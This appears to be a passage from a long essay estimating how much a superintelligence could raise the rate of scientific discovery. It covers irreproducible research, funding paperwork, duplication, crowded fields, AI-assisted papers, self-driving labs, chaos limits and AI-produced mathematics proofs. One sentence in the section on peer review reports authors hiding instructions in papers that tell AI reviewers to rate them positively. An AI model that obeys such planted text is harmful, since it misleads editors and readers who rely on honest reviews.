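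A superintelligence could do much of this rescue work, because the work is mostly reading and asking questions. About 60% of trial reports describe the treatment well enough for a doctor to use it, and Chalmers and Glasziou report that checking references, contacting authors and searching further can raise this to 90%. A system that had read everything could also stop scientists from repeating settled work. In a survey of researchers whose trials had been added to existing reviews of the evidence, only 11 of the 24 who replied had known about those reviews when they designed their studies.

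Unreliable results are a separate loss. Freedman, Cockburn and Simcoe (2015), in *The Economics of Reproducibility in Preclinical Research*, estimated that the United States spent about $28 billion a year on preclinical research (work on cells and animals that comes before trials in people) that other scientists could not reproduce, about half of the total. They collected low and high estimates of how often errors occur in study design, materials, laboratory protocols, and analysis and reporting. The failure rate could be as low as 18% if the errors all fell in the same studies, or as high as 88.5% if no study had more than one kind of error. Their 50% is a rounded midpoint between these extremes, based on a small number of studies.

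Direct attempts to repeat experiments have often failed. *Embedding data provenance into the Learning Health System to facilitate reproducible research* reports that the drug company Bayer could replicate only a quarter of 67 academic papers, and that Amgen, another drug company, could replicate 6 of 53 cancer studies. These rates probably overstate the problem in preclinical research as a whole, because drug companies check the findings that look most promising, and surprisingly large effects are more likely than ordinary ones to be flukes.

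The m implied by these failures depends on how many studies fail and how much a failed study is worth. If half of all studies fail and a failed study has no value, halving the failure rate gives an m of 1.5. Freedman and colleagues say that such research still brings some return. If a failed study is worth half as much as a sound one, m falls to 1.17, or to 1.05 if only 18% of studies fail to begin with. One estimate from clinical research puts the extra cost of better quality control at 15–25%, which would cancel the whole gain in the case where m is 1.17.

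A superintelligence could make some checks almost free. Even simple software can find mistakes that reviewers miss. In 2016 Michèle Nuijten and co-authors used a program that recalculates reported statistics to check thousands of psychology papers, and found at least one inconsistent figure in about half of them. But *Reproducible image handling and analysis* puts the cost of irreproducible analysis and reporting at $7 billion a year, only a quarter of Freedman's total. Most of the rest comes from poor study design, which a superintelligence could correct before the work began, and from faulty materials, which someone has to test in a laboratory.

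Some of those tests are already cheap. Checking a cell line, for example, costs about $200. Between 15% and 36% of the cell lines used in research may be contaminated or mislabelled, so a scientist who thinks she is studying breast cancer may be studying something else. Buying good cells and checking them every year would take about 0.2% of a typical grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Yet only a third of laboratories usually test their cells, which a lack of intelligence can't explain. Freedman and colleagues note that much of the cost of a bad result falls on whoever later tries to turn it into a treatment.

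### Funding rules and paperwork

In 2011 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding biology research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds individual scientists for at least five years, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. A standard NIH grant funds a particular project, usually for a shorter period, and is harder to renew after a failure. They compared 73 Hughes investigators with about 400 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of the investigators.

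After their appointment, the Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison suggested they would have otherwise, and 96% more papers that ranked among the top 1% by citations. They also produced more flops, as expected if they took bigger risks. But Hughes's selection panels may have seen promise in these scientists that their earlier publications did not reveal. Investigators also receive generous funding and prestige, so the rules may not account for all of the gain. An average scientist might use the same freedom less well. Applying the 39% to everyone would therefore give a high estimate of m.

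Paperwork affects far more scientists. In a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of American universities and funding agencies, researchers estimated that they spent 44% of their time on federally funded projects on applications, reports and other requirements. Danielle Herbert and co-authors estimated that Australian scientists spent about 550 working years preparing 3,727 proposals for a single funding round in 2012. About four-fifths of the proposals failed. These figures may overstate the waste, because planning an experiment is useful even if it isn't funded, and people who resent paperwork may have been more likely to answer the survey.

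If a superintelligence halved the 44% of lead scientists' time that doesn't go to research, their research time would rise from 56% to 78%, an increase of 39%. Discoveries would rise by less, because laboratories would have no more equipment or assistants. If 10% more research time from lead scientists produces about 4% more discoveries, discoveries would rise by about 14% (m = 1.14). If the superintelligence saved only a third as much time, m would be 1.05.

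AI that only wrote applications faster might save nothing, since every applicant could use it. In 2025 the NIH limited each scientist to six applications a year, after some used AI to submit large numbers and one submitted more than 40 in a single round. The saving would be more certain if funders dropped most applications and let a superintelligence assess scientists from their data, code and past results. This would require funders to accept its judgement and scientists to let it see their failures.

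### Choosing problems

Scientists might choose different problems if they had more freedom. Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu, who ran a fast-moving fund for pandemic research, surveyed its recipients in 2021. Of these, 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding however they liked.

Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, tried to measure how much scientists' usual choices of experiment slow science down. They built a network of molecules from biomedical papers published between 1976 and 2010, linking two molecules if they appeared in the same paper. An experiment could revisit a known link, join two molecules that were close together, or connect distant parts of the network. They described how scientists chose experiments using a formula with five adjustable parameters,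 including how strongly scientists preferred well-studied molecules.

The team then used a supercomputer to test thousands of other strategies. They measured efficiency by the number of experiments needed to find a given share of the links now known (Philip Ball, *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*). Concentrating on well-known molecules works in a young field, where many experiments succeed. In a mature field, riskier experiments find new links faster, but scientists had become more cautious as their fields aged. In a related study of similar data, papers were six times more likely to repeat known links than to create new ones (UChicago Medicine, *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, 2015).

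The comparison does not translate directly into a value of m. Counting links gives a trivial connection the same weight as a cure, and Ball notes that a scientist can learn something very useful about how a known drug works without adding any link. The test also benefits from hindsight, because it covers only links that someone eventually found. Some repetition is also useful, because many results turn out to be wrong.

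Simple arithmetic can illustrate the loss from duplication. Suppose 100 laboratories each independently pick one of 100 equally promising experiments at random. On average, they will cover 63 different experiments. A coordinator who assigned one to each laboratory would cover all 100, an increase of 58%. The actual gain should be much smaller, because scientists already talk to one another and the experiments they neglect are often less promising than the ones they crowd into. If coordination captured a quarter of the 58% gain, measured in logarithms, m would be 1.12.

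Sharing failures would reduce duplication even without a coordinator. In *No result, no problem?* (Ball, 2016), the quantum physicist Alexander Lvovsky says that many groups in his field work on similar or identical problems, so publishing negative results would quickly remove dead ends. Sharing failures would also make false beliefs easier to correct. In the model from *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, scientists often come to accept false claims unless journals publish enough negative results.

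But a failed experiment is hard to interpret. The physicist Andrew Murray told Ball that an experiment can find nothing because the data were noisy, the equipment was broken or the researchers measured the wrong thing. A superintelligence could learn more from failures if laboratories gave it their raw instrument records instead of just reporting that the experiment had not worked. It could also read a million such records, which would answer the common complaint that scientists already have too much to read.

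Too much coordination could also slow discovery. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists tried to solve complex statistical problems. Groups consistently found better solutions when their members could share information less efficiently, probably because when everyone sees the leading answer early, they all start improving it and nobody looks for a different one. In simulations in *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, populations of scientists with one dominant strategy also did badly on at least one measure of progress. A superintelligence that assigned research would need to keep some groups apart, make sure they used different methods, and distrust its own view of which problems matter.

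### Crowded fields

A good idea can still go unnoticed after publication. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They compared years when a field published few papers with years when it published many. When electrical engineering grew from about 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the most-cited 1% of papers increased their share of citations from 8.6% to 16.7%. The least-cited half's share fell from 43.7% to about 20%.

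The most-cited papers also stay at the top for longer in large fields. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's is 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000. Chu and Evans think that overloaded readers judge new work by how it relates to famous papers, and that ideas arriving too quickly crowd one another out before any can spread.

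They also used a measure of disruption, which counts a paper as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the older work it built on. The share of papers that score in the top 5% on this measure falls from 8.8% in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.6% in a field with 100,000. The number of these highly disruptive papers still rises from 88 a year to about 600, which is nearly seven times as many from a hundred times as many papers. Large fields therefore still benefit from additional work, though much less than in proportion.

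Fields tend to grow as they age, and a mature field may have fewer surprises left. Chu and Evans found an effect of size beyond that of time, but cannot rule out other explanations. Alexander Petersen and co-authors argue that scores on the disruption measure fall automatically as reference lists get longer. Citations don't measure how many good ideas readers missed, so any figure for m here is a guess.

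A superintelligence could read all 100,000 papers and judge each on its merits. It could also connect fields that rarely cite each other. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to thick blood, while another showed that fish oil thins blood. Hardly anyone had cited both sets. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later gave the idea some support. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* reports that scientists connect only a small percentage of the known facts about compounds, genes and diseases, and connect them faster when the facts were already close in the citation network. Many of the missing connections would be worthless, and finding a promising one would not by itself persuade a laboratory to work on it.

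### What AI has done to research so far

AI has helped individual scientists publish more, but it may also have drawn them towards the same subjects. Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million natural science papers in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI-assisted papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and later papers that built on them engaged less with one another. AI users tended to move towards areas with plenty of data.

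The threefold difference does not mean that AI tripled anyone's output, because well-funded and ambitious scientists were probably quicker to adopt AI and would have published more anyway. The narrowing is small and could also reflect who chooses to use AI, since people who like working with large datasets are more likely to use it.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more favourable, finding that AI adoption was associated with greater novelty and more citations on all the main measures, although the results depended on how scientists used AI. Research that adapted AI to a particular field's needs scored highly on both impact and the novelty of what it studied. The two findings are compatible. If 100 chemists all use AI to study the same new class of materials, each paper may be novel for chemistry, but the chemists together will cover less ground than before.

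Language models have had a more direct effect on the number of papers. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review. It compared scientists who began using language models for writing with similar scientists who did not, before and after the change. Adopters' output rose by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on field and background. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of users with non-users, but a scientist might also start using a language model because she has several papers to finish, which would make the model's effect look larger than it is.

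Complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but among papers written with AI it was a sign of a worse one. Editors who once rejected clumsy manuscripts quickly now have to study the methods of many polished ones. The same research found that researchers who adopted AI cited more varied work, including newer and less famous papers, which is more encouraging for crowded fields.

The extra output should count as a rise in m only if it contains extra discoveries. If a laboratory uses AI to split one result into two papers, its output doubles, but it has discovered nothing more and everyone else has more to read. m could even fall if Chu and Evans are right that publishing too many papers slows a field's progress.

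Peer reviewers have started using AI too. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, Nitya Thakkar and co-authors sent some reviewers AI-generated suggestions for making their reviews clearer and more specific. About 27% of those reviewers revised their reviews, which became longer and more informative, but the share of papers accepted did not change significantly. For the 2026 conference, the detection company Pangram estimated that 21% of the reviews were entirely AI-written. Some authors have responded by hiding instructions in their papers that tell AI reviewers to be positive, and in July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints that did this.

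### Whether a more capable system would change this

Better AI might reverse the narrowing of topics. Current tools work best where data already exist, so they reward scientists who study well-measured things. Hao and colleagues call for systems that help scientists gather new kinds of data, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. A superintelligence with access to laboratories could gather such data and would depend less on the data past scientists collected. But scientists who need to publish soon would still have reason to ask it for safe projects.

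Researchers publish so many papers mostly because of their incentives. Suppose a university promotes whichever of two candidates has more papers. If AI doubles both candidates' output, the same person is promoted and the committee has twice as much to read. Either candidate would still hurt their chances by writing fewer papers, so a more capable writing tool would only lead to more of them.

Universities and funders could use the same technology to judge quality directly. Mathijs de Vaan, one of Kusumegi's co-authors, wants to find out whether language models can identify the better and more rigorous papers, according to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026). If a superintelligence could do this reliably, a committee could ask each candidate for three papers and ignore the rest. Authors would then use their own AI to write papers that the judge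 rates highly. This would do little harm in mathematics, where the judge can check a proof line by line, but more in fields where it has only the author's word that an experiment took place.

Science may be easier to reform than a national economy because a few funders can change the rules for everyone they pay. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) found that 57% of large heart-disease trials funded by a branch of the NIH before 2000 reported a significant benefit on their main measure. After researchers had to register their trials and declare that measure in advance, 8% did. Other changes may have contributed, but the drop suggests that researchers had been choosing their measures after seeing the results, and that a simple rule made this much harder. People designed that rule without a superintelligence, but a superintelligence could make many more such rules practical by checking every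 study against its original plan.

### A range for m

Multiplying the four gains would overstate the total, partly because the same study can have several faults. Suppose that 20 of every 100 studies needlessly repeat earlier work and 20 are unreliable, with 10 studies counted in both groups. Taken separately, fixing each fault seems to offer a gain of 25% (100/80), and multiplying the two gives 56%. But 70 of the studies are already sound, so fixing the other 30 would raise the number of sound studies by only 43% (100/70).

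The losses also share causes. Pressure to publish leads young scientists to choose safe problems, so the results for the Hughes investigators already include some of the gain from better problem choice. Researchers have also tended to measure losses where they expected them to be large, as in clinical trials and the most crowded fields. Particle physicists already plan experiments in groups of thousands, and would probably gain less from better organisation.

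The first three rows of the table use the calculations above. The high estimate for problem choice is the full 58% from the example of 100 laboratories, and the low estimate assumes that scientists already coordinate as well as they usefully can. The figures for attention are guesses. The last row removes a third of the combined gain, measured in logarithms, to allow for overlap and selection, and that third is also a guess.

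| Source of gain | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reliable results | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| Better funding and less paperwork | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| Problem choice and less duplication | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.58 |
| More attention for new ideas | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Simple product | 1.10 | 1.57 | 3.95 |
| m after allowing for overlap | 1.07 | 1.35 | 2.50 |

A defensible range for m from organisation alone is therefore about 1.1 to 2.5, with a middle estimate of about 1.35. The low end is likely if universities keep rewarding the number of papers and AI mainly helps people write them. Values above 2 would require funders to change how they pay scientists, laboratories to share their failures, and a superintelligence to direct much of the work without making everyone think alike. The range excludes any gain from drawing better conclusions from the same data. If reaching the middle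 estimate took 20 years, the yearly number of discoveries would grow about 1.5 percentage points faster in those years.

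## How a superintelligence could change scientific method

Better funding rules and fewer duplicated studies would produce more discoveries from the methods scientists already use. A superintelligence might also improve the methods themselves, by learning more from existing data, choosing experiments that settle questions sooner, and using patterns too complicated for a person to state. The gains would differ sharply between subjects, depending mainly on how easily someone can check an answer.

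### Drawing more from existing data

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued in *That Alien Message* (2008) that scientists waste most of the information in their observations. In his short story, stars flicker in a coded pattern aimed at Earth. The pattern makes a grid containing about half a megabyte of data, and the next grid arrives ten years later. The people in the story are much cleverer on average than real people, and by the fifth grid they understand the physics behind the pattern well enough to predict almost exactly what they will receive. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could do something similar with ordinary video. He writes that it would already be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rate Newton's theory as more likely.

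He accepts that a given amount of data can support only so many conclusions. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But 20 perfectly informative bits are enough to pick one theory out of a million, and a single photograph contains millions of bits. He concludes that the limit is far above what human scientists achieve.

But most of those bits have nothing to do with gravity. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, points out that the twenty-first frame of a falling apple adds very little to the first twenty. A better camera would not help much either, because two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that each would move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze would push them billions of times harder. A video of two apples falling side by side even looks like evidence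 that masses don't attract each other, because the apples don't move closer together as they fall. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in the 1790s, but he needed a ball weighing about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and a case to keep out draughts.

The same post includes pictures of an apple and some grass, which titotal then reveals to be computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither theory of gravity, so a system that deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

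Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows why cleverness cannot get round this problem. For two theories A and B,

new odds of A against B = old odds × (probability of the data if A is true ÷ probability of the data if B is true).

Suppose a physicist thinks Newton's theory is ten times as likely as Einstein's. Both theories give the fall that the camera recorded the same probability, so the odds stay at ten to one however many frames she watches. A superintelligence with the same starting odds would only reach the same answer sooner. Observations of Mercury would change the odds, because its orbit turns by about a hundredth of a degree a century more than Newton's theory predicts. If those observations have a probability of 0.9 under Einstein's theory and 0.001 under Newton's, they are 900 times as likely under Einstein's, and the odds move to 90 to one in its favour.

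Mercury's orbit also provides some support for Yudkowsky. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported its odd motion in 1859, and Einstein explained it in 1915, so the evidence was available for 56 years before anyone thought of the right theory. Bayes' rule can only compare theories that someone has proposed. A system that proposed better ones might therefore make many discoveries from old data. It might also notice that two apparently equivalent theories make different predictions about archived data that nobody had checked.

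AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, is probably the best-known success of this kind. It learned to predict the shapes of proteins from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over five decades. It would have had little to learn from if those laboratories hadn't designed experiments to reveal these shapes. Few other subjects have an archive as large, accurate and relevant.

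### Choosing the next experiment

When the existing data fit several theories, a scientist needs an experiment whose result the theories disagree about. Statisticians measure the value of an experiment by its expected information gain, the amount by which its result is likely to reduce uncertainty:

expected gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after seeing the result.

They measure uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss, and eight equally likely possibilities amount to three bits.

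Suppose one of eight genes makes a bacterium resistant to an antibiotic, and a biologist can switch off any group of genes to see whether the resistance disappears. If she switches off one gene, she will probably learn only that it was the wrong one, so she gains an average of 0.54 bits of information. If she switches off four together, either result rules out four genes, so she gains one bit. She can find the gene in three experiments by halving the group each time, compared with an average of 4.4 if she tests one gene at a time. With 1,024 genes, she would need 10 experiments instead of an average of more than 500.

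Choosing experiments well therefore matters most when there are many possibilities and each experiment has to wait for the one before. If the biologist could grow eight cultures side by side, she could test every gene separately and find the answer in one round. Noise also reduces the gain. If the test gives the wrong result one time in ten, switching off four genes yields only 0.53 bits, and she will need about twice as many experiments.

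The calculation also covers only the possibilities she has listed. If resistance depends on two genes working together, halving would lead her to one of them and she might never look for the other. A superintelligence could compare thousands of theories at once, but it might gain more by thinking of a possibility everyone else had left out.

### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

Several laboratories already let software run the whole experimental cycle. A typical system uses a statistical model to predict the result of each possible experiment and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. The system picks an experiment, a robot mixes the ingredients and an instrument measures the result. The system then updates its model and picks the next experiment.

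It often makes sense for such a system to try something that will probably turn out worse. Suppose the best recipe so far converts 72% of a raw material into product. The model predicts 70% for a similar recipe, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 60% for a very different one, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the very different recipe is more likely to beat the record, with a 27% chance compared with 16% for the similar one.

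*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji et al., 2025) reviewed published comparisons and found that self-driving laboratories typically needed about a sixth as many experiments as a reference method to reach the same result. But the reference method was often random sampling, and an experienced chemist would probably have done better than that. Also in 2025, researchers at North Carolina State University reported a laboratory that measured reactions continuously while the conditions changed. It collected at least ten times as much data as one that waited for each reaction to settle.

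In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the language model GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for a robotic laboratory and reduced the cost of making a protein by 40% compared with the previous best method. They showed this for only one protein, and with so many reactions, the volume of work may have mattered as much as the choice of experiments.

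Automation can also produce mistakes faster, especially when the same system interprets its own results. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their automated A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and co-authors re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that the lab had made no new materials. They attributed the mistaken claims partly to unreliable automatic analysis of X-ray patterns.

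These systems need a goal that an instrument can measure, such as yield or cost. Nobody has measured what share of research spending goes to searches of this kind. If it were a tenth, and each search needed only a sixth as many experiments, the savings would pay for about 9% more research overall. If it were a third, they would pay for 38% more.

### Patterns that nobody can state

Noah Smith suggests that AI could find "cloud laws", regularities that are real and useful but too complex for a person to grasp or explain. Researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind human conversation, with little success, but language models learned to converse without anyone writing such principles down. Smith thinks turbulence, plasmas and perhaps economies might have similar regularities.

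Weather forecasting gives this idea some support. GraphCast, a DeepMind system from 2023, learned from about four decades of past weather without being programmed with the equations for how air moves. It could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures. But its training data came from a physical model that had combined scattered observations into a complete record of the atmosphere, so GraphCast still depended on laws that people understood.

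A pattern that predicts well can mislead anyone who acts on it. In the 1990s researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and one learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Their risk was lower because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment was saving them. If a hospital had relied on the model to decide whom to send home, some of these patients might have died. The researchers noticed the problem because that model produced rules they could read. They decided against a more accurate neural network, partly because they could not see what else it had learned.

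People also use what they understand about one problem to solve the next. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians thought the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said a deeper understanding of the equations could lead to better models of turbulence and aircraft lift. An aircraft maker would care much more about those models than about whether the equations can break down.

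The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in his 2026 conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* that human understanding is central to the purpose of science. He expects new jobs in working out what AI's solutions mean.

Economic growth may not always require people to understand why a discovery works. People took aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. A superintelligence could apply its own methods to the next problem even if no one else could follow them. The lack of understanding would be most serious where people have to judge whether a result is safe, because they would have to test each new use separately instead of reasoning from a cause they understood.

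### Noise, chaos and a ceiling on intelligence

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as a technology like electricity (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many real-world outcomes contain irreducible error, meaning randomness that no forecaster can remove, and that people often already forecast nearly as well as this randomness allows. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

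Statisticians divide a forecaster's average squared error into parts:

average squared error = (systematic error)² + error from limited data + irreducible noise.

Better reasoning and more data can shrink the first two terms but not the third, noise. If noise makes up 80% of the error, even a perfect forecaster can reduce the error by only 20%.

*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, tries to estimate how much forecasting could still improve. It uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, the best AI forecaster about 30, professional forecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. Extrapolating from past advances in forecasting and chess, the essay puts the possible maximum for AI between 56 and 85. If a prediction market gave a 50% chance to an event that was going to happen, a forecaster scoring in that range would, on average, give it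 a chance of between 54% and 62%. That improvement would be valuable to a bank or a ministry, but the forecasts would still be far from certain. The essay calls some of its inputs guesses, and AI had not yet overtaken the professionals, so this evidence does not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor.

Some noise looks irreducible only because nobody has measured its cause. About one in twenty patients who took the HIV drug abacavir had a dangerous allergic reaction, apparently at random. In 2002 researchers linked the reaction to a gene variant. In a later trial, doctors tested patients for the variant before giving them the drug, and none of those patients had a confirmed reaction. Without a genetic test, even a superintelligence could not have predicted which patients would react, though it might have suggested looking at their genes sooner.

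Chaos limits prediction even when a system follows exact laws, because tiny errors in measuring its present state grow until the forecast is useless. If errors double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by about 20 days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the limit is stricter than this, because errors grow fastest at the smallest scales. If measuring details half as large adds 24 hours to a forecast, and each further halving adds 63% as much time as the one before, even perfect instruments would add less than three days.

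Lorenz's work led meteorologists to put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) suggests the limit may be much longer. Its researchers used machine learning to adjust the starting conditions of forecasts for past dates, and the adjusted forecasts remained skilful for at least 33 days. But they could make these adjustments only because they already knew what weather had followed. The improvement was also smaller when they used the adjusted starting conditions in a different model, so part of it probably came from cancelling the first model's errors. AI weather models may also understate chaos. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that one did not reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors.

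Narayanan says that a surprising number of tasks resemble weather forecasting, in that people already perform close to the limit of what is possible. This is plausible for predicting elections and wars, but most inventions don't require anyone to predict a chaotic system far ahead. An engineer can design a better battery without knowing where each ion will be next year. Nobody can forecast every gust of wind on a flight, but an autopilot keeps the aircraft level by measuring and correcting many times a second.

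François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, thinks that intelligence has an upper bound. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, which brings only marginal improvements once the ball is nearly round. He grants that machines will be faster and have better memories, but thinks people can get many of the same advantages from tools. Bayes' rule supports him up to a point, because a reasoner who has drawn every conclusion that the data allow cannot improve by being more intelligent. Yudkowsky also accepts that there is a bound, but thinks people are much further below it than Chollet does.

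Chess gives one measure of how far human experts can fall short of perfect performance. People had studied the game for centuries, and a chessboard hides no information, yet the best programs can now give top players an advantage of 2.4 pawns and still play them about evenly, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay. But chess programs can practise against themselves millions of times, and biologists can't repeat their experiments nearly as often.

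### Mathematics in late 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that, according to OpenAI, the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of its chatbot.

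OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The company revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without that list, other mathematicians can't tell what kinds of problem the model can't solve.

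Sutherland worries most about the proofs that no computer has checked. Lean, a programming language for proofs, breaks an argument into steps so simple that a computer can verify each one. About a third of the October results came with such a formal proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI. By late November, about 42% of the main results had one, according to Infobae. The model had formalised every argument in an earlier, smaller release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI estimated that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at its usual prices.

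Reports conflict about whether outside experts have approved the October results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed them, but International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them.

A formal proof also shows only that the statement written in the code is true. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who wants to learn how the computer-checked proof works could therefore spend months on the wrong argument. In October OpenAI announced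 a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, but withheld it while a committee of five physicists considered whether it was correct.

Formal checking of mathematical proofs has become much faster. Quanta Magazine reports that in September AI agents at Anthropic took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In November the company said its agents could do it in 30 hours. That month the start-up Axiom Math announced that it had formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that runs to tens of thousands of pages, and had found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers along the way.

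Some mathematicians also question how much of the Navier–Stokes solution was the model's own work. People were already close to solving the problem, and Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on it, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. The October results are harder to dismiss because there are so many of them. Even if a quarter fail, the model will have made progress on hundreds of problems, each within hours. This counts against the idea that human mathematicians were close to a ceiling, although speed and patience might explain the results just as well as deeper intelligence.

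### Why mathematics is a poor guide to biology

There is much less evidence from other subjects. In September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* reported that a group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group had already done most of the work, the case suggests that AI can help finish a discovery, but it is weak evidence that AI could have started one.

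Kirgis and co-authors (July 2026) ran a cleaner test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two machine-learning papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors, who had already thought about the questions in depth, rejected both of the resulting papers. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may judge a rival to their own paper harshly. Still, the result fits Narayanan's view that AI is much better at tasks with a clear way to check the result than at tasks that need judgement. Machine-learning experiments run entirely on computers, so research that needs a laboratory should be even harder for AI.

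Unlike a well-posed mathematical problem, a question about a living cell does not contain everything needed to answer it. Two explanations of how a protein works may fit every existing measurement, and a superintelligence would then need new measurements to tell which is correct.

Checking an answer also costs far more in biology than in mathematics. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 ideas, of which 50 are right. In mathematics, if the AI writes formal proofs, a computer can reject the 950 wrong ones cheaply. If each idea needs a £50,000 laboratory experiment, testing them all costs £50 million, or £1 million per correct idea. A better reasoner that was right 20% of the time would reduce that to £250,000. Even if every idea were right, each would still cost £50,000 if people insisted on testing it. In this example, better reasoning could therefore make discoveries at most 20 times cheaper, unless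 it also made the tests cheaper.

Laboratory tests also make mistakes, whereas Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof. If the experiment confirms 80% of correct ideas and 5% of wrong ones, it would confirm 40 correct ideas and about 48 wrong ones from the original 1,000, so more than half of the apparent discoveries would be false. With the better reasoner, it would confirm 160 correct ideas and 40 wrong ones.

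Answers to some biological questions can be checked quickly, somewhat as in mathematics. A laboratory can read a short DNA sequence within hours, and independent judges checked AlphaFold's predictions against structures that other laboratories had measured but not yet published. A superintelligence would probably make its fastest progress on questions like these. Alzheimer's disease would be much harder, because a trial has to follow patients for a year or more to see whether a drug has slowed their decline.

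## Steps in research that thinking cannot shorten

If a superintelligence designed an Alzheimer's drug in an afternoon, it would still have to wait to find out whether the drug worked. How much it could speed up a field depends on how much of researchers' time is spent thinking rather than waiting for cells to grow, patients to enrol and builders to finish.

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar argument about parallel computers in 1967, and the formula that bears his name applies to any project. If a share p of the project's time becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

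1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

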